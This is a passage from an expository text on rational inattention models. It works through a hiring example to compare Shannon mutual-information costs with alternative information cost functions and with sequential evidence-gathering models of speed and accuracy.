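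The posteriors must average to the prior, and this determines how often she hires. At a prior of 0.5, she must hold each posterior half the time, so she hires 73.1% of good applicants and 26.9% of bad ones. Her gross payoff is 2.31, the information costs 1.11, and her net payoff is 1.20.

At a prior of 0.7, the equations for h and r do not change, so the posteriors remain 0.731 and 0.269. They must average 0.7, so she holds the higher belief 93.3% of the time. She now hires 97.4% of good applicants and 83.6% of bad ones. Her net payoff is 4.02, barely more than the 4 from hiring at once, because her prior is close to the point at which she would stop learning. The 80% test would cost her 1.64 at this prior and add only 1 to her gross payoff.

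If the prior is below 0.269 or above 0.731, no weighted average of the two posteriors can equal it, so the employer learns nothing and acts on her prior. Halving λ to 5 moves the posteriors to 0.119 and 0.881, so she also studies some applicants she would previously have decided on immediately.

| Prior | λ | Good applicants hired | Bad applicants hired | Gross payoff | Cost of information | Net payoff |
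|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 2.31 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 97.4% | 83.6% | 4.31 | 0.29 | 4.02 |
| 0.85 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 7.00 | 0 | 7.00 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 3.81 | 1.64 | 2.17 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 96.0% | 30.3% | 5.81 | 1.23 | 4.58 |
| 0.85 | 5 | 99.4% | 76.3% | 7.31 | 0.29 | 7.02 |

At a prior of 0.5, the employer spends more on information when it is cheaper. At 0.7, cheaper information greatly reduces the share of bad applicants she hires but also slightly reduces the share of good ones. With λ = 10, she rejects so few applicants that she hardly ever rejects a good one.

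### Why the posteriors stay put

With a fixed test, a change in the prior changes the posteriors. In the Shannon model, the employer adjusts the test so that she ends up with the same two posteriors, and the prior affects only how often she reaches each one. She hires when the test leaves her 73.1% sure, whatever her prior.

The result holds only if the prior stays between the posteriors and there are enough actions. In Engh's version of the argument, each additional action the person takes provides one equation linking the posteriors. If she takes as many different actions as there are states, and the equations are independent, they determine every posterior without the prior. With three states and only two actions, there is one equation too few, and a change in the prior can alter the posteriors.

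This adjustment can give equally able applicants from different groups different chances of being hired, because the employer looks for different evidence about them. Suppose she believes that 70% of applicants from one group are good and 60% from another. With λ = 10, she hires 97% of the good applicants and 84% of the bad ones from the first group, but 87% and 48% from the second. Maćkowiak and colleagues mention gender and race as characteristics that could shape an employer's prior in this way.

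In Sims's 2003 model, people have a fixed capacity for information instead of a unit cost. For any single problem, the solution has the same form, where λ is now the value of a little more capacity. At a prior of 0.5, an employer with a capacity of 0.111 behaves like one with λ = 10, but the two behave differently when the problem changes. If all payoffs double, the employer with the unit cost raises her accuracy from 73.1% to 88.1%, while the employer with the fixed capacity stays at 73.1% because she was already using all of it.

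### A simple algorithm

Larger problems rarely have a solution that one can write down as a formula, because the overall probabilities are circular. As *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) explains, they depend on the probabilities in each state, which in turn depend on them. The usual remedy is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm from information theory:

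1. Guess the overall probabilities, giving every action a positive one.
2. Calculate Z for each state and then the score of each action.
3. Multiply each overall probability by its action's score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities stop changing, then use the choice rule to find the probabilities in each state.

When the prior is 0.7 and λ = 10, hiring has a score of 1.185 if the first guess is that the employer hires half of all applicants. Multiplying the guess by this score gives the next guess, 0.592, and the next two rounds give 0.663 and 0.716. The guess reaches 0.862 after ten rounds and takes several dozen more to settle at 0.933. Convergence is slow because the prior is near the edge of the learning range, where scores stay close to 1. At a prior of 0.5, the first guess of one half is already correct.

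The algorithm works because of another result of Matějka and McKay's. The best overall probabilities are those that maximise

λ Σ μ(ω) ln Z(ω),

and the maximum equals the net payoff. For the employer with a prior of 0.5, this is 10 × (0.5 × ln 1.859 + 0.5 × ln 0.684) = 1.20, as before. The function is concave, so a method that keeps climbing cannot get stuck on a lower peak. The problem is also much smaller than the original one. With 10 actions and 1,000 states, a modeller has to find 10 numbers instead of 10,000. The same property helps with data: *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) uses it to calculate choice probabilities without solving for the information structure.

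Sometimes several sets of overall probabilities are optimal, for example when two actions have the same payoff in every state. Matějka and McKay show that whenever there are several optima, the person could drop at least one of the actions without being worse off. If she can choose from a continuous range, such as any price, Engh's results justify replacing the range with a fine grid.

### The solution as a picture

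The Shannon model can also be solved geometrically, without a formula for choice probabilities. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026), which studies how advice affects what people go on to learn, presents this solution for every information cost that equals an expected reduction in uncertainty.

For each belief p, take the best payoff available at that belief and add λ times its entropy. In the hiring example this gives the curve

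F(p) = max(0, 20p − 10) + 10H(p).

The net payoff from any information structure is the expected value of F at the posteriors, minus 10 times the entropy of the prior. The employer can't change the entropy of her prior, so she chooses the information structure that maximizes the expected value of F. If there are two posteriors, this expected value is the height, at the prior, of the straight line between the two points on the graph of F.

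The entropy term makes the curve bend downwards, while the kink in the payoff at 0.5 creates a dip in the middle. The best straight line spans the dip and touches the curve on either side without crossing it, so its slope must match the curve's at both points. The curve has a slope of 10 at p = 0.269 and p = 0.731, and so does the line joining these points. Following the curve outside these points and the line between them gives the smallest concave function that never falls below F. The employer's net payoff is the height of this function at the prior, minus 10 times the prior's entropy.

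At a prior of 0.5, the line has a height of 8.13 and the curve 6.93. The difference, 1.20, is what the employer gains by learning. At 0.7 the gain is only 0.02, and outside the two points it is zero. All priors between the two points use the same line, so they lead to the same posteriors. The employer also never aims for certainty. Entropy rises infinitely steeply from p = 0 and falls infinitely steeply to p = 1, so the line can't touch the curve at either end.

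*Rationally Inattentive Behavior* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2019) has a related drawing that shows only the cost. It turns the entropy curve upside down and shifts it so that it is zero at the prior. A line joins the points on the curve at the two posteriors, and the cost is λ times the height of this line at the prior. In the paper's example, a person with a prior of 0.5 ends up with a posterior of 0.8 a quarter of the time and 0.4 otherwise. The height is 0.063, so with λ = 10 the cost is 0.63.

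### Normally distributed uncertainty

Many decisions involve choosing a number, such as a price. Suppose a manager sets a price y when the ideal price is ax. She does not know x, a market condition such as a change in her costs, and a is how strongly the ideal price responds to it. She loses r(ax − y)², where r measures the stakes. Her prior for x is normal with mean zero and variance σ².

Maćkowiak and colleagues use the choice rule to show why the best signal here is x plus normally distributed noise. With a squared loss, exp(u/λ) is a bell-shaped function of the price. If the manager's prices are normally distributed overall, the rule makes prices and market conditions jointly normal, which is consistent with that assumption. Since the problem has only one solution, this joint normal distribution is the optimal one.

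The manager then only has to choose the variance v that remains after the signal. The entropy of a normal distribution is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, so she minimises

ra²v + (λ/2) ln(σ²/v).

The solution is v = λ/(2ra²), provided that this is below σ². If it isn't, she learns nothing. Attention is the share of the variance that she removes:

attention = max(0, 1 − λ/(2ra²σ²)).

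With λ = 2 and r = a = 1, the manager reduces the variance to 1 from any higher starting value. Her attention is 0.75 if the original variance was 4, 0.5 if it was 2, and zero if it was 1. Similarly, the employer in the hiring example aimed for the same degree of certainty from different priors.

Attention also determines how strongly the price responds. Because the signal is noisy, the manager gives some weight to her prior, and her price moves on average by the ideal amount times her attention. If her costs rise by 1 and her attention is 0.75, she raises the price by 0.75 on average. This widens the differences in how strongly the prices of different products respond. Suppose σ² is 2 and the ideal price responds by 1 for one product and by 2 for another. Attention is 0.5 for the first product and 0.875 for the second, so the actual responses are 0.5 and 1.75. The second price responds 3.5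 times as much as the first, but would respond only twice as much with perfect information.

### Why firms may watch their own costs and neglect the economy

Individual prices often change a lot, but the general price level responds slowly to events that affect the whole economy. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt proposed an explanation in 2009 that uses the formula for attention. In their model, a firm's ideal price depends on conditions specific to the firm and on the wider economy, and the manager learns about each from a separate signal. Firm-specific conditions vary much more, so the manager gives them more attention.

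Let λ = 2 and r = a = 1 as before, and let the variance be 4 for the firm's own conditions and 1 for the wider economy. The manager's attention is then 0.75 to her firm's conditions and zero to the wider economy. She raises her price by 0.75 on average when her own costs rise by 1, but leaves it unchanged when the whole economy's costs rise by 1. If all managers behave like this, individual prices are flexible even though the general price level is rigid.

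This result depends on the assumption that the manager gets a separate signal about each condition. She needs to know only the sum of the two conditions, which has a variance of 5. If she could observe a noisy signal of the sum, her attention would be 0.8, her price would respond equally to both conditions, and her loss and information cost would total 2.61 instead of 3.39. Maćkowiak and colleagues defend separate signals by arguing that following one's own business and following the economy are different activities. They add that the results are similar if managers watch sales, the wage bill or productivity, since none of these combines the two conditions in the right proportions and managers prefer the ones that mostly reflect their own firm. Their defense is plausible for a firm without a ready-made indicator of its ideal price but weak for other firms.

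A manager with two products can also choose which combination of conditions to follow. In a model by Kőszegi and Matějka, presented in the same review, the ideal prices of two substitutes respond more strongly to the difference between the products' conditions than to their sum. The manager therefore devotes more attention to the difference, and sets the gap between her prices more accurately than their overall level.

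### Delay in repeated decisions

When a manager sets prices repeatedly, inattention makes her respond slowly as well as cautiously. In each period she combines a new noisy signal with her estimate from earlier periods, so her estimate and her price adjust gradually to a change.

Suppose the seller's costs jump by 1, the increase then fades by 10% per period, and she gives equal weight to the new signal and her old estimate. With perfect information, her price would jump by 1 and then fall back. With noisy signals, its average response is 0.50 at first, 0.68 after one period, 0.71 after two and 0.68 after three. The average response therefore peaks two periods late, and a mistake in one period partly carries over into the next. She attends more closely when the stakes or her uncertainty are greater, which shortens the delay.

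When she decides repeatedly, she also has a reason to learn about things that do not affect her current payoff. Maćkowiak and colleagues report that if future costs depend on costs in several past periods, the best signal usually includes some of those past costs, because they help her predict future ones. For decisions without the squared loss, Steiner, Stewart and Matějka proved in 2017 that the choice rule keeps its logit form, except that the overall probability of each action depends on her past actions.

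## Choosing a cost function

A cost function assigns a cost to every information structure, including those the decision maker never uses. In the Shannon model, this cost is λ times the mutual information, and several results in the hiring example depend on that formula. For instance, the employer never aimed for certainty, and whenever she learned anything, she ended up with one of the same two posteriors. Other formulas lead to different behaviour, so a modeller needs a reason for choosing one.

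### What the choice commits a modeller to

Bloedel and colleagues set out three properties of a cost function that are safe to assume because no record of a person's choices could contradict them. An uninformative structure costs nothing. A structure that is at least as good as another in every decision problem costs at least as much. Averaging the signal probabilities of two structures produces a structure that costs no more than the average of their costs.

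A specific formula also determines whether the cost of a test depends on what the employer already believes, whether a second identical test costs as much as the first, whether similar states are harder to tell apart than different ones, and how steeply the cost rises as the test approaches perfect accuracy.

### The case for and against mutual information

Coding theory provides one justification for mutual information. Suppose a clerk assesses hundreds of applicants perfectly and sends the employer the results. If half of the applicants are good, he needs an average of at least one binary digit per applicant, whatever code he uses. If 99% are good, he can report only the exceptions, and about 0.08 digits per applicant are enough. Sims had this kind of cost in mind, and a predictable report plausibly takes less attention than an unpredictable one.

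The other argument is tractability. Besides providing the logit rule and the simple algorithm, the Shannon model lets a modeller merge states that have the same payoffs without changing the predicted behaviour. Caplin, Dean and Leahy call this property invariance under compression. For example, if there are a thousand kinds of applicant but each is either good or bad for the job, the modeller needs only two states.

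Each argument has a drawback. The coding argument makes the price of a test depend on the prior. With λ = 10, the price of the 80% test falls from 1.93 at a prior of 0.5 to 1.02 at 0.85 and 0.08 at 0.99. This is odd if the employer has to pay someone to run the test, since a laboratory doesn't lower its fee for customers who are already fairly sure of the result.

Merging states removes any notion of similarity between them, so under mutual information, telling an urn with 49 red balls out of 100 from one with 51 is as easy as telling one with 10 from one with 90. *The Cost of Information*, by Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2023), is the main source of an alternative and illustrates the problem with a screen of 100 red and blue dots. A person earns a fixed reward for naming the more common colour, and every number of blue dots within a symmetric range is equally likely. Mutual information predicts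 that she is right as often when 51 dots are blue as when 99 are. Psychologists have long found otherwise, and Dean and Neligh's experiments on rational inattention reject the prediction directly.

Pomatto and colleagues answer part of this criticism themselves by separating the cost of processing information from the cost of producing it. Someone reading a newspaper can read the last digit of national income as easily as the first, although statisticians find the last digit far harder to measure. Mutual information may therefore describe the reader's cost well, but not the statistician's. This defence does not apply to the dots, which are hard to count even though they are in plain view.

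### Other measures of uncertainty

The smallest change to the Shannon model is to replace entropy with another measure of uncertainty. This gives the posterior-separable costs, which Caplin, Dean and Leahy introduced as a class.

One such measure is the variance of the state, p(1 − p). At a prior of 0.5, a test with accuracy q lowers the variance from 0.25 to q(1 − q), so the test costs k(q − 0.5)², where k scales the cost. In the hiring example, each percentage point of accuracy adds 0.1 to the employer's gross payoff at this prior. She never buys a perfect test when the cost is based on entropy, but with variance she does if k is 10 or less, because even the last point of accuracy then costs her no more than 0.1.

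All posterior-separable costs share some features of the Shannon model, including the geometric solution. Denti showed in *Posterior Separable Cost of Information* (2022) that, with these costs, some best strategy always uses no more actions than there are states. If the measure of uncertainty is also the same at every prior, the employer's two posteriors don't change when her prior does.

De Oliveira and Mensch (2026), in *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences*, ask what these costs imply about a person who can choose between menus of actions before learning anything. Two conditions are equivalent to a posterior-separable cost that meets a mild smoothness requirement:

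- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* Suppose the employer gains nothing if she can offer a trial contract as well as hire or reject, and nothing if she can offer an internship instead. Then she also gains nothing from having both extra options.
- *Ignorance equivalence.* For every menu there is a single action that she values as much as the whole menu, and adding this action to the menu gains her nothing.

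In the Shannon model with a prior of 0.5 and λ = 10, the equivalent action pays 6.20 if the applicant is good and −3.80 if the applicant is bad. Its expected payoff is 1.20, the same as the decision maker's net payoff from learning and then deciding. Both conditions follow from the straight line in the geometric solution. An extra action is useless if its curve stays below the line, and adding two such actions together is also useless because both curves stay below it.

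### Putting the price on the test

A modeller can also put the cost on the test itself instead of on beliefs, as Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini do in *Experimental Cost of Information* (2022). At a single prior the two approaches are equivalent, because the prior and the test together determine the posteriors, but they differ when the prior changes. As the employer's prior that an applicant is good approaches certainty, both posteriors from the 80% test do too, so the reduction in any finite measure of uncertainty approaches zero. A cost based on such a measure therefore cannot represent a laboratory's fixed fee unless the measure changes with the prior.

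Pomatto and colleagues' cost doesn't depend on the prior. They assume that two independent tests cost the sum of their separate prices, and that a test that works half the time, and otherwise shows nothing, costs half as much as one that always works. They also assume that equally informative tests cost the same and that the cost has no jumps. The only formulas that satisfy all these conditions have the form

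cost = Σ β(ω,ω′) Σ P(s|ω) ln[P(s|ω)/P(s|ω′)],

where the outer sum runs over all ordered pairs of different states and the inner sum over the signals s. The inner sum, known as the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the average strength of the evidence for ω against ω′ when ω is true. The coefficient β(ω,ω′) is the price of one unit of that evidence. Prices of independent tests add up because the logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum.

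The assumption that a test that works half the time costs half as much as a reliable one is justified because the employer could otherwise get the same information for less. If the unreliable test cost more than half the full price, she could toss a coin and run the reliable test only if it landed heads, which would cost half the full price on average. If it cost less than half, she could repeat it until it worked, which would take two attempts on average and cost less than the reliable test.

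Mutual information and the cost proposed by Pomatto and colleagues treat repeated tests differently. At a prior of 0.5, a test that is 80% accurate has a mutual information of 0.193 nats, and a second independent test adds only 0.126. Pomatto and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands on one side 80% of the time, where the observer doesn't know which side. Under mutual information, watching it forever costs only about 3.6 times as much as watching one flip, whereas under their cost, 100 flips cost 100 times as much as one. Their cost suits a company that telephones customers to learn about demand, since 100 calls cost ten times as much as 10 unless the survey has large fixed costs.

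The coefficients need not be symmetric, so proving a claim can cost more than refuting it. In Pomatto and colleagues' example, someone wants to know whether all swans are white. One test has a small chance, ε, of turning up a non-white swan if there is one. Another has the same chance of revealing that all swans are white if they are. With suitable coefficients, the test that can prove the claim costs about ln(1/ε) times as much as the one that can refute it, or about seven times as much if ε is 0.001. If the cost function is mutual information and the prior is even, the two tests cost the same.

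Constant marginal cost also has an implausible implication. If all the coefficients are positive, any test that can rule out a state completely has infinite cost. This includes the background check from the hiring example, which only bad applicants can fail, although real employers buy such checks cheaply. The check's mutual information at a prior of 0.5 is only 0.216.

The employer's posteriors also change with her prior. Suppose the two coefficients are equal and set so that, at a prior of 0.5, she chooses a test that is 73.1% accurate, as in the Shannon model. At a prior of 0.7, she hires when she is about 71% sure that the applicant is good and rejects when she is about 31% sure, compared with 73% and 27% at a prior of 0.5.

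### What the last few points of accuracy cost

The costs also differ in how fast they rise with accuracy. Take two equally likely states and a test that is right with probability q in each. Under mutual information, it costs ln 2 − H(q) for each unit of λ. Under constant marginal cost, it costs

(2q − 1) ln[q/(1 − q)],

up to a constant. Each result is evidence of strength ln[q/(1 − q)], which points the right way with probability q and the wrong way with probability 1 − q.

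| Accuracy | Mutual information | Constant marginal cost |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.131 | 0.549 |
| 90% | 0.368 | 1.76 |
| 99% | 0.637 | 4.50 |
| 99.9% | 0.685 | 6.89 |
| 100% | 0.693 | infinite |

The scales differ, so costs can be compared only within a column. Going from 75% to 99% multiplies the cost by 4.9 under mutual information and by 8.2 under constant marginal cost. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than 8% under mutual information but 53% under constant marginal cost. The choice of cost can therefore greatly change the results of a model in which people need near-certainty, such as one about safety inspections, even if both costs lead to the same results for rough checks.

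### Making similar states harder to tell apart

With constant marginal cost, the coefficients can also reflect how similar two states are. For numerical states, Pomatto and colleagues make each coefficient inversely proportional to the squared distance between the two states. They derive this rule by assuming that difficulty depends only on distance and that a measurement with a standard normal error costs the same whatever values the state can take. Telling 49 balls from 51 with a given accuracy then costs 1,600 times as much as telling 10 from 90. If national income per head can be any whole number from 20,000 to 80,000, finding out whether it is even costs about 6,700 times as much as finding out whether it is above 50,000.

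Hébert and Woodford (2021), in *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs*, build similarity into a posterior-separable cost. The modeller groups the states into neighbourhoods, which may overlap. The cost is the sum, over all neighbourhoods, of how much the person learns about which state in the neighbourhood is true, weighted by the neighbourhood's probability and a coefficient for its difficulty. Telling apart two states that share no neighbourhood adds nothing to the cost in itself.

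Suppose an applicant's grade is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, only adjacent grades share a neighbourhood, and each coefficient is 1. Learning whether the applicant is in the top or bottom half costs 0.35, because the employer only has to distinguish grade 2 from grade 3. Learning whether the grade is odd or even costs 1.04, because she has to distinguish the grades in every adjacent pair. Under mutual information, each would cost 0.69.

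If the state varies continuously, this approach leads to a cost based on *Fisher information*, which measures how quickly the signal probabilities change as the state changes. For a choice between two actions, let p(t) be the probability of choosing the right-hand action when the state is t, and π(t) the density of the prior. The cost is

λ ∫ π(t) p′(t)² / [p(t)(1 − p(t))] dt.

A steep change in behaviour between neighbouring states is expensive, and a sudden jump is infinitely so.

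Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, uses this cost to explain a common finding in psychology. A psychometric curve shows how often people give a certain answer as a stimulus becomes stronger. For example, it can show how often people say the right-hand light is the brighter of two as it becomes brighter relative to the other. In experiments the curve is usually S-shaped. If the cost were mutual information and a correct answer earned a fixed reward, the curve would be a step, flat on either side of the point where the lights are equally bright.

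Zhang simplifies the problem by writing p(t) = [1 + sin w(t)]/2, which turns the fraction in the cost into the square of w's slope. With a uniform prior, λ = 1 and states running from 0 to 1, the best w satisfies

w″(t) = −¼ u(t) cos w(t),

where u(t) is the payoff advantage of the right-hand action and w has zero slope at both ends. The same equation describes a pendulum without gravity that a changing force pushes sideways. To solve it numerically, one guesses the starting value of w, follows the equation to the other end, and adjusts the guess until the slope there is zero.

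The main result is that the curve is S-shaped whenever the prior is uniform, u rises with the state and the person learns anything. Its slope increases up to a single point and then decreases. Hébert and Woodford had shown that the curve bends upwards in a low region and downwards in a high one, but not that it switches between the two only once. Zhang also proves that the person either always takes the same action or takes both with positive probability in every state. If the problem is symmetric, higher stakes make the curve steeper in the middle and bring it closer to 0 and 1 elsewhere.

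Psychologists often include a "lapse rate" in the curves they fit to people's choices, to account for mistakes people make even when the stimulus is strong. Zhang simulated choices from the model and fitted such a curve to them. The fitted lapse rate at each end of the curve fell from about 21% when a correct answer earned 20 to about 1% when it earned 160. Apparent lapses may be a response to low stakes, although this exercise used no real data.

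States can also be similar in ways other than being close together on a line. In experiments by Tversky and Russo (1969), people could easily tell which of two rectangles was larger if they differed only in width or only in height, but made more mistakes if they differed in both. Bloedel and colleagues propose a cost called *nested Shannon entropy* for such cases. The modeller sorts the states into nests, which may overlap, and sets one unit cost for learning about nests and another for learning about the states within them. If the two unit costs are equal, the total cost reduces to mutual information.

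In their example, a dot appears in one of four quadrants of a screen. The three bets are on whether it is up or down, whether it is left or right, and whether it lies on a particular diagonal. With suitable nests and a near-zero price for learning about them, people are almost always right about the first two bets but still make mistakes about the diagonal. They get the diagonal right 73% of the time if a correct bet pays 1 and the price of learning within nests is also 1. Mutual information implies equal accuracy on all three bets. Hébert and Woodford's cost can't produce the pattern either, because near-perfect accuracy on the first two bets would imply near-perfect accuracy on the diagonal.

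### Costs based on statistical distance

Bloedel and colleagues also offer a way to change how the cost rises with accuracy while keeping much of the Shannon model's simplicity. They compare the signal probabilities in each state with a single reference distribution, chosen to be as close as possible to all of them. The cost is the average distance from the reference, weighted by the prior. If the signal probabilities are the same in every state, the cost is zero. With Kullback–Leibler divergence as the distance, the cost is mutual information.

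They call this family *Csiszár information*, after the mathematician Imre Csiszár. If there are at least three states and the distance is smooth, mutual information is the only member of the family that always predicts the same behaviour as some posterior-separable cost. With other distances, a person may need more actions than there are states. But under these costs, similar states are no harder to tell apart than dissimilar ones, so the costs do not solve the problem of the coloured dots.

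Ui (2026), in *Information Acquisition with α-Divergence Costs*, studies a version of this approach with one extra parameter, α. Mutual information is the case α = −1. Suppose there are two equally likely states and a correct guess earns w. For α above −1, with s = (1 + α)/2, the best accuracy q solves

[2(1 − q)]^(−s) − (2q)^(−s) = s w/λ,

where λ again scales the cost. As the reward grows, the probability of a mistake falls exponentially under mutual information but only in proportion to w^(−1/s), or faster, when α is above −1. A higher α therefore means a weaker response to large rewards. If α is below −1, the person becomes perfectly accurate once the reward is large enough. If α is 1 or more, perfect accuracy has an infinite price.

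The parameter α also affects which actions people take. If α is at least −1 and below 1, every action they ever take has a positive probability in every state, as in the Shannon model. If α is below −1, they never take an action in states where its payoff is too low. If α is 1 or above, they may use a few actions in every state and others only in states where those are the best available. In one of Ui's examples with α = 3, a person sometimes takes a safe action worth 0 and sometimes the best action, worth 2, but never one worth 1.

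To estimate α, Ui uses an experiment by Dean and Neligh in which 52 people each made 50 guesses at each of four reward levels. Accuracy rose only slightly with the reward. If people differ in λ but share the same α, the best estimate of α is 3.18, and values from about 2.2 to 4.7 are compatible with the data at the 5% level. Mutual information fits much worse. If everyone must also have the same λ, the estimate rises to about 24. Some people were accurate even for small rewards and others guessed almost at random even for large ones, so neither group had much room to respond, and assuming a single λ means wrongly attributing all of this flatness to α.

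We can learn from the estimate how fast costs rise, but not which family of costs is right. Ui notes that in a symmetric problem with two states, the α-divergence cost has the same form as a posterior-separable cost that uses powers of the posterior. Distinguishing the two would require an experiment with more states or an uneven prior.

The hiring example shows how much the choice of cost function matters. In the table below, the prior is 0.5 and each cost function is scaled so that the employer chooses 73.1% accuracy at the original payoffs.

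| Cost | Original payoffs | Payoffs doubled | Payoffs ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in variance | 73.1% | 96.2% | 100% |
| Mutual information | 73.1% | 88.1% | 99.995% |
| Constant marginal cost | 73.1% | 84.6% | 97.3% |
| α-divergence, α = 3.18 | 73.1% | 80.0% | 90.5% |

With payoffs ten times as large, the decision maker makes about one mistake in 22,000 decisions under mutual information and almost one in ten under the α-divergence cost. A researcher with data from only one level of stakes could not distinguish these costs.

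### Matching the cost to the problem

A modeller should first identify which activity the cost represents. Mutual information is a reasonable starting point when the person reads existing reports and no state is naturally harder to recognise than another. Constant marginal cost suits repeated sampling, and judgements of size, brightness or distance call for a cost that depends on how similar the states are. If the conclusion concerns a large change in stakes, it is worth solving the model under two cost functions that rise at different rates.

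The alternatives are usually harder to solve. Bloedel and colleagues point out that the cost functions proposed by Hébert and Woodford and by Pomatto and colleagues have simple formulas, but that no simple formula is known for the behaviour they imply.

| Property wanted | Cost that has it | Price paid in tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Logit choice probabilities and a fast algorithm | Mutual information | None: this is the benchmark |
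| A different rise in cost near certainty, with the geometric solution intact | Posterior-separable cost with another measure of uncertainty | Often no formula for choice probabilities |
| The same price for a test at every prior | Cost set on the test, including constant marginal cost | Posteriors move with the prior, so each prior needs a new solution |
| Independent repeats that cost the same each time | Constant marginal cost | A coefficient for each ordered pair of states, and usually a numerical solution |
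| Nearby states that are harder to tell apart | Neighbourhood cost, or constant marginal cost with coefficients based on distance | Usually a numerical solution; with Fisher information and two actions, a differential equation |
| Questions about two features that are harder than questions about one | Nested Shannon entropy | The modeller must specify the nests, but formulas for the posteriors exist |
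| A weaker response to high stakes | α-divergence cost with α above −1 | One more parameter, and more complicated rules for which actions people take when α is 1 or more |

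## Modelling difficult problems and the time they take

The cost functions so far assign a cost to an information structure as a whole, as if the employer ordered a test and got the result at once. In an interview, she learns gradually and can stop when she has heard enough. Models of gradual learning predict both how long people take and how often they are right, which helps researchers work out what makes one problem harder than another.

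### When to stop gathering evidence

Suppose an applicant is equally likely to be good or bad. A correct decision pays r more than a wrong one, and each unit of interviewing time costs c. The value of r is 10 with the hiring payoffs used so far.

During the interview, the employer keeps a running total of the evidence, the *log-likelihood ratio*. This is the logarithm of how many times more likely her observations are if the applicant is good than if the applicant is bad. Since she starts from even odds, a total of x means odds of e^x to 1 that the applicant is good. The total drifts up by ρ per unit of time if the applicant is good and down by ρ if not. It also fluctuates randomly, with a variance of 2ρ per unit of time. The evidence speed ρ is low in a complex problem.

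Wald's rule from the ammunition tests also applies to evidence that arrives continuously. The employer should hire once the total reaches some threshold b, reject once it reaches −b, and keep gathering evidence in between. The threshold stays constant because she can't recover the time she has already spent, so her prospects depend only on the current total.

When she stops, the odds that she is right are e^b to 1, so

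accuracy = 1/(1 + e^−b).

If the applicant is good, the total ends at b with this probability and at −b otherwise. Its average final value is therefore b tanh(b/2), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. It moves towards that value at an average speed of ρ, so

expected time = b tanh(b/2)/ρ.

Raising b slightly adds r/[4 cosh²(b/2)] to the expected reward per unit of b, and (c/ρ){tanh(b/2) + b/[2 cosh²(b/2)]} to the expected cost. At the best threshold the two are equal. Multiplying both by 2 cosh²(b/2) and rearranging gives

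sinh b + b = rρ/(2c).

The left-hand side rises with b, so a higher reward, a smaller penalty for time or faster evidence raises the threshold. The next table gives the solution for r = 10 and c = 1.

| Evidence speed ρ | Threshold b | Accuracy | Expected time | Employer's net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 0.44 | 1 | 73% | 1.06 | 1.25 |
| 1.13 | 2 | 88% | 1.35 | 2.45 |
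| 2.60 | 3 | 95% | 1.04 | 3.48 |
| 6.26 | 4 | 98% | 0.62 | 4.20 |

The employer takes almost as long over the hardest problem as over the easiest, but she is wrong 38% of the time on the hardest and 2% on the easiest. When evidence arrives faster, she reaches any given level of confidence sooner, but she also aims for more confidence because gaining it takes less time. In hard problems the second effect is larger, so the interview gets longer as evidence speeds up. In easy problems she is already nearly certain and has little reason to aim higher, so the interview gets shorter. The longest interviews occur when accuracy is about 87%, whatever the values of r and c.

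Gonçalves (2024) proves in *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* that, as long as the person gathers any evidence, accuracy falls with complexity while expected time rises and then falls, even if one of the two mistakes is worse than the other. Time still doesn't move in a single direction if people discount the future instead of losing a fixed amount for each moment they spend.

### What response time reveals

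In the table, a time of about 0.6 fits both the hardest and easiest problems, so response time alone can't always show how hard a problem is. Yet researchers often treat slow answers as a sign of a complex problem, including in studies of lotteries, loans and portfolios.

Response time is a good guide to difficulty if people don't adapt their threshold. Suppose the employer always stops at b = 2, perhaps because she can't tell a hard case from an easy one beforehand. Her accuracy is 88% at every evidence speed, and her time falls steadily from 7.46 at the lowest speed to 0.24 at the highest. In the hardest case she would do far better tossing a coin. In a later version of the paper, Gonçalves (2026) distinguishes these cases in the same way. Time increases with complexity under a stopping rule fixed from outside, but not when people see how complex the problem is and adjust to it.

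Judging ability by speed has the same problem. In Gonçalves's model, people choose how hard to work at each moment, and abler people have a lower cost of effort. The best effort is constant over time and proportional to ability, so someone twice as able gathers evidence twice as fast at the same cost per unit of time. Slightly more than doubling a person's ability moves her down one row of the table. She becomes more accurate on all problems, but slower on hard ones and faster on easy ones. Students who hand in an exam early may have found it easy or given up. Gonçalves cites several psychological studies in which abler people were quicker at simple tasks and slower at complex ones.

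If an experimenter knows the right answers, as when people judge which colour of ball is more common, she can measure complexity by accuracy. She can't do this for a choice of insurance plan, because the best plan depends on the buyer. For such choices, Gonçalves proposes adding a small bonus to one option and recording how much more often people choose it. The bonus hardly affects people who are nearly sure which option is better, but easily sways those who have learned little. In the hiring example, the bonus could be a subsidy of 0.1 for each hire.

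| Evidence speed ρ | Time if she adapts | Time if b is always 2 | Rise in share hired after a subsidy of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 7.46 | 1.88 points |
| 0.44 | 1.06 | 3.50 | 0.79 points |
| 1.13 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0.21 points |
| 2.60 | 1.04 | 0.59 | 0.06 points |
| 6.26 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.02 points |

The subsidy ranks all five problems correctly. It also works for a population with varied tastes, provided the mix is the same in the problems being compared. In practice, though, telling a rise of 0.06 points from one of 0.02 would take a huge sample, so the method seems better suited to identifying hard problems than to ranking easy ones. The problems must also have equal stakes, since a bonus of 0.1 sways people more when they lose less from a mistake.

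### Sampling over time and paying once

The stopping problem is closely related to the one-off costs of the previous section. To be right with probability q, the employer needs a threshold of ln[q/(1 − q)], and the expected time is

(2q − 1) ln[q/(1 − q)]/ρ.

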